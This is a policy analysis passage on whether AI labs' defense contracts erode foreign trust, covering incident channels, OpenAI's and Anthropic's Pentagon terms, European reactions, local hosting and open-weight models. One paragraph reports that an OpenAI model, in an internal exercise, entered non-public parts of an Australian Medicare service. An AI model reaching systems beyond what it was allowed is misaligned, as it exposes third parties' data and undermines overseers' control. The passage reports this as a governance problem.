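Governments can't run an incident channel without the labs. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, but governments have the power to act in a crisis. If an American model gets out of control, the lab will probably know first, and the US government can warn China only after the lab tells it what happened.

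OpenAI recently disclosed an incident that shows how this might go wrong. In June, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. As a close American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack.

If the model had entered a hospital network in Shanghai instead, Washington would have told Beijing that it was an accident, and most of the evidence would have come from OpenAI, which supplies the Pentagon's classified networks. Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that explanation. Xiao warns that when trust is low, a government may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

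Defense work would make a lab's explanation of an accident harder for Beijing to believe, because an accident and a cyber operation can look the same from outside. A lab without military customers would be more credible, though perhaps only slightly, since Beijing might assume that any American company would lie for its government in a crisis.

The governments could rely less on the lab's account if they agreed in advance what evidence to share. Christopher LaRoche notes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they still have no common criteria for when to warn each other or how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. For an accident like the one in Australia, these could include logs of the instructions the model had received, so that Chinese engineers could check at least part of the lab's account themselves.

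## Can limits on military use or local hosting reduce the loss of trust?

AI labs could try to keep the trust of people abroad by limiting their work for the US military, or they could give foreign customers enough control that those customers have less need to trust the labs. The table gives rough judgments of how well five remedies address the five concerns described earlier.

| Remedy | State access to user data | Protections only for Americans | Use against one's own country | Siding with Washington | Moral objection |
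|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines in contracts | No | No | A little | A little | Partly |
| The same limits for all nationalities | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Separate government models and staff | A little | No | No | No | No |
| Local hosting with customer-held keys | Mostly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Open weights on the customer's own computers | Yes | No | No | Mostly | No |

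Publishing contracts and letting in outside auditors help people find out whether the other remedies work. They are not in the table because they don't remove any danger themselves.

### How critics received OpenAI's amendments

If the Pentagon crosses one of OpenAI's red lines, the company can end the contract. OpenAI says it also runs the model for the Pentagon only in the cloud, uses software to look for forbidden requests, and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that keeping the model in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on the weapon itself. That is a reasonable argument about drones, but a model in the cloud could still help draw up a list of targets.

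Sam Altman admitted that the original deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on March 2, 2026 OpenAI published new terms on Americans' privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called terms such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" "weasel words", because the government has long said that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally while spying on foreigners. A ban on intentional surveillance might therefore stop very little.

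Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, was more positive. He gave OpenAI credit for publishing the terms and thought their exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA was meaningful. But he asked whether the NSA could get another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it, and whether OpenAI would keep the exclusion. He also pointed out that the government uses "surveillance" to mean collecting data, so searching data it already has might not count.

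Most of this criticism was about Americans. Laperruque mentions that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. He calculates that if 1% of them were Americans, the military was collecting sensitive data on nearly a million Americans. On the same assumption, OpenAI's clause would not protect the other 97 million, even if the Pentagon tracked them deliberately.

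Another objection, which a critic raised in Fortune (2026), was that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the government from changing the policies the contract refers to. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it identifies the surveillance laws by the year Congress first passed them, and Congress has amended them since.

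### Could the labs protect everyone?

A lab could replace "U.S. persons" with "anyone" in its ban on mass surveillance. It would then have to refuse to help analyze the communications of a whole population, but it could still do some intelligence work, such as helping the Pentagon study a particular foreign general's messages.

There is a legal argument for such a rule. Privacy International quotes the UN human rights chief, who says human rights law does not permit indiscriminate mass surveillance, because nobody can assess whether it is necessary and proportionate for each person. Microsoft set a commercial precedent after the Unit 8200 report with a promise that covers civilians in every country.

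Anthropic has not gone that far. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), Amodei supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". American law lets agencies collect foreigners' communications in bulk, so "lawful" does not exclude much. Anthropic would probably lose some of its intelligence customers if it made a wider promise.

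Kristina Irion, who studies data law at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that contracts can solve the problem. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026), she argues that only limits built into the model would reliably deter mass surveillance, and that labs won't build them because they would be bad for business. She wants the EU to demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data as Americans have, and eventually binding international rules. The US government is unlikely to agree to either soon.

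Even a lab that protected everyone from mass surveillance by the Pentagon would still have to obey legal demands for its users' chats.

### Keeping government work separate

Labs can give defense customers their own models, networks and staff with security clearances. Anthropic says it was the first to make custom models for national security customers. Keeping defense work separate makes it less likely that a French hospital's data ends up on a system the military uses, but it doesn't protect the hospital from a legal demand for that data.

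A separate model can also make people more suspicious, because it may come with looser rules, as Claude did for the Pentagon. OpenAI uses this point against its rivals, saying it does not give the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off".

The separation is also incomplete. In the contracts The Intercept obtained, all four labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and on where AI is heading. Those briefings need not include customer data, but people abroad have no way to check whether they do.

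### Publishing contracts and checking compliance

OpenAI had better terms within days of the reaction to its published contract extracts, which suggests that publication can improve a contract. The documents The Intercept has obtained about Google and xAI contain no oversight section like the one the government redacted in OpenAI's contract.

The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

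An independent auditor could inspect a lab's systems and report whether data passes from the commercial service to defense customers. Checking whether the military respects the lab's limits on use would be much harder, because that requires access to classified networks. The Pentagon is very unlikely to let in an auditor from Germany or Brazil, and an American with a security clearance might not be able to publish the results.

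European regulators can't fill this gap. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that from August 2026 the EU's AI Office can evaluate the safeguards of advanced models used in Europe, but that the AI Act's military exemption still applies.

### Did refusing the Pentagon earn Anthropic trust abroad?

If limits on military use earn trust, Anthropic should have gained the most, because it lost its Pentagon business by keeping two of them. It did gain downloads, including in Germany, and several European politicians tried to attract the company.

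London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited Anthropic to expand in his city and praised its "approach to safety and governance", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, he accused the Trump administration of trying to "intimidate and punish" the company. Britain's technology department drew up its own proposals, including a bigger London office and a dual stock market listing, with support from the prime minister's office, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*.

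London seems to attract AI labs whether or not they refuse the Pentagon. In April Anthropic announced a London office for up to 800 people, about four times its staff there. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just announced its first permanent office in the city.

Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the European Commission to offer Anthropic a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich. He also wanted European pension funds to invest in the company, though he thought the plan had little chance. DW reports that the head of the country's AI industry association found the idea very nice but unrealistic, because Anthropic depends on American investors and cloud companies.

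Mieves told DW that Anthropic's refusal showed it cared about "the protection of the individual", which suited European law. That principle is broader than the one Anthropic defended. Its red line on surveillance covers only Americans, and Amodei had written that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to American defense once they are reliable enough.

Human rights groups were more careful about what Anthropic had refused:

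- Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) directed its criticism at the Pentagon, which it thought unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on weapons after rejecting Anthropic's.
- The Institute for Human Rights and Business praised the company's stand. But IHRB's *Anthropic’s line in the sand* (2026) also asked it to adopt a human rights policy and explain publicly how the military had used its systems in Iran.
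- Four groups, including Access Now, filed a court brief that supported neither side. A lawyer for one of them called Anthropic's restrictions "meager", according to Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). She said they allowed mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States and mass civilian deaths in war.

Access Now and Amnesty International also led more than 200 organizations in demanding an end to AI in military targeting, as Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* reported. Neither of Anthropic's red lines would satisfy that demand.

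Most European governments said very little about the dispute. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* attributes this partly to fear of weakening the alliance with Washington. We therefore can't tell from their near-silence whether Anthropic's refusal impressed them.

### Did the NSA reports change anyone's mind?

The *Financial Times* report about Anthropic's engineers at the NSA came out in early June. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the report said there were about six engineers and did not confirm whether the agency was using Mythos for attacks.

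Three weeks later, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to look into bringing Anthropic to the EU. He wrote that the company saw the ethical use of AI as "a core conviction", according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The Decoder also noted that the NSA reportedly used Anthropic's models and that the company had not tried to prevent mass surveillance abroad. Either the NSA reports had not put Pröll off or he had not paid them much attention.

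Members of the European Parliament were less friendly at a hearing on July 14. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, asked how Anthropic was making sure nobody "weaponized" its model "for geopolitical gain". She told Politico afterwards that the company "doesn't care about Europe". But White reports that the committee was annoyed because Anthropic had sent a technical employee instead of its head of public policy.

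Searches found no politician who withdrew an invitation because of the NSA work, and no survey that asked Europeans about Anthropic before and after the reports. The politicians who courted the company also wanted jobs and access to its models, which they could want without trusting it. Anthropic's refusal clearly earned it some goodwill, but there is little evidence that people abroad now trust it with sensitive data.

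### What if Washington puts pressure on the lab?

All these promises depend on a company that the US government can pressure, as it pressured Anthropic. The June directive, which told agencies to drop suppliers that set such limits, makes the next lab more likely to give in. A foreign customer therefore has to trust both the lab and the US government.

Moving the lab to Europe would not remove this risk. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that Pröll did not say whether he wanted a subsidiary, a European stake or something else. A subsidiary would still have an American parent. Even if the headquarters moved, US export controls could still cover technology Anthropic had developed in the United States.

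Technical control protects a customer even if the lab would give in to pressure, because the lab can't hand over messages it can't read or switch off computers it can't reach. The Pentagon had this kind of control over Claude on its own systems, and a foreign ministry could reasonably ask for the same.

### An American model in a German ministry

In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that they planned to start in 2026. It would run on Microsoft technology in German data centers belonging to Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary.

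Suppose a ministry in Berlin uses a service like this to prepare for tariff talks with Washington, and only the ministry holds the keys that decrypt its stored chats. If an American agency orders OpenAI or Microsoft to hand over those chats, the companies can provide only unreadable text. Local hosting also reduces the worry that led the European Parliament to disable built-in AI features on lawmakers' devices. The Parliament's technical staff could not guarantee the security of data that some features sent to the cloud, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Stands Firm on AI Act, Despite US Retaliation Threats*.

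But the server has to decrypt each prompt while the model works on it, and anyone who controls the server at that moment could copy the text. So it matters a lot whether SAP's staff or an American company's staff run the machines, and who supplies the software updates. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and prove which software is running, but the ministry would then have to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American too.

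The service could also stop. If Washington banned foreign access to the model, a copy in Germany might keep running, but only if it didn't need to contact OpenAI's or Microsoft's servers. SAP does a lot of business in the United States, so it might switch the model off to avoid breaking American export law. Even if SAP left it on, the ministry would get no more updates.

Hosting a model in Germany would make the ministry safer from surveillance, but it wouldn't change how OpenAI trained the model. Officials could test whether the model gives worse advice on trade disputes with the United States, but nobody can yet rule out a hidden bias by inspecting a model's weights. Local hosting also wouldn't affect what OpenAI does for the Pentagon, so a German who objected to AI in targeting would have as much reason to object as before.

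### What national partnerships offer

OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, offers governments versions of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, and help building data centers. OpenAI said it would coordinate this work with the US government and that partner countries would also invest in its wider data center program. Having computers on its own soil may appeal to a country that mainly fears losing access, but the coordination may worry one that fears the lab will side with Washington.

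Anthropic's partnerships are mostly about education. Anthropic gives teachers across Iceland access to Claude, works with Rwanda's government to bring AI education to hundreds of thousands of learners, and provides Claude to students at the London School of Economics. It has also signed a memorandum with the government of Singapore. These programs may create goodwill, but teachers' access to Claude doesn't give their government any control over it.

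### Downloading the model

Running an open-weight model on its own computers would give a ministry more control than local hosting, because the developer could not see the prompts or switch the model off. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models, but they don't release the weights of their best ones.

The most capable open models are Chinese. The German Marshall Fund notes that they reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 does, and that US export controls can't cut off the supply. The Decoder warns that Europe would only trade dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing, because a Chinese developer could change its license or stop releasing its best models. That is a risk for future versions, but the copy already on the ministry's computers would keep working and only gradually fall behind newer models.

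Open weights make it harder to limit military use. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, although its license prohibited military use. People who object to AI in warfare therefore have reason to prefer a closed model with enforceable limits, while people who worry about their own data have reason to prefer an open one.

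Few ministries need to use one model for everything. Marc Warner, a co-founder of the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that sovereignty is "a continuum" and that Europeans should seek control over the most important parts of their AI systems. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that doing without the best American models now would weaken Europe's cyber defenses. A ministry could use an American model to look for flaws in public software, which would reveal few secrets, and use an open model on its own computers to prepare for tariff talks.
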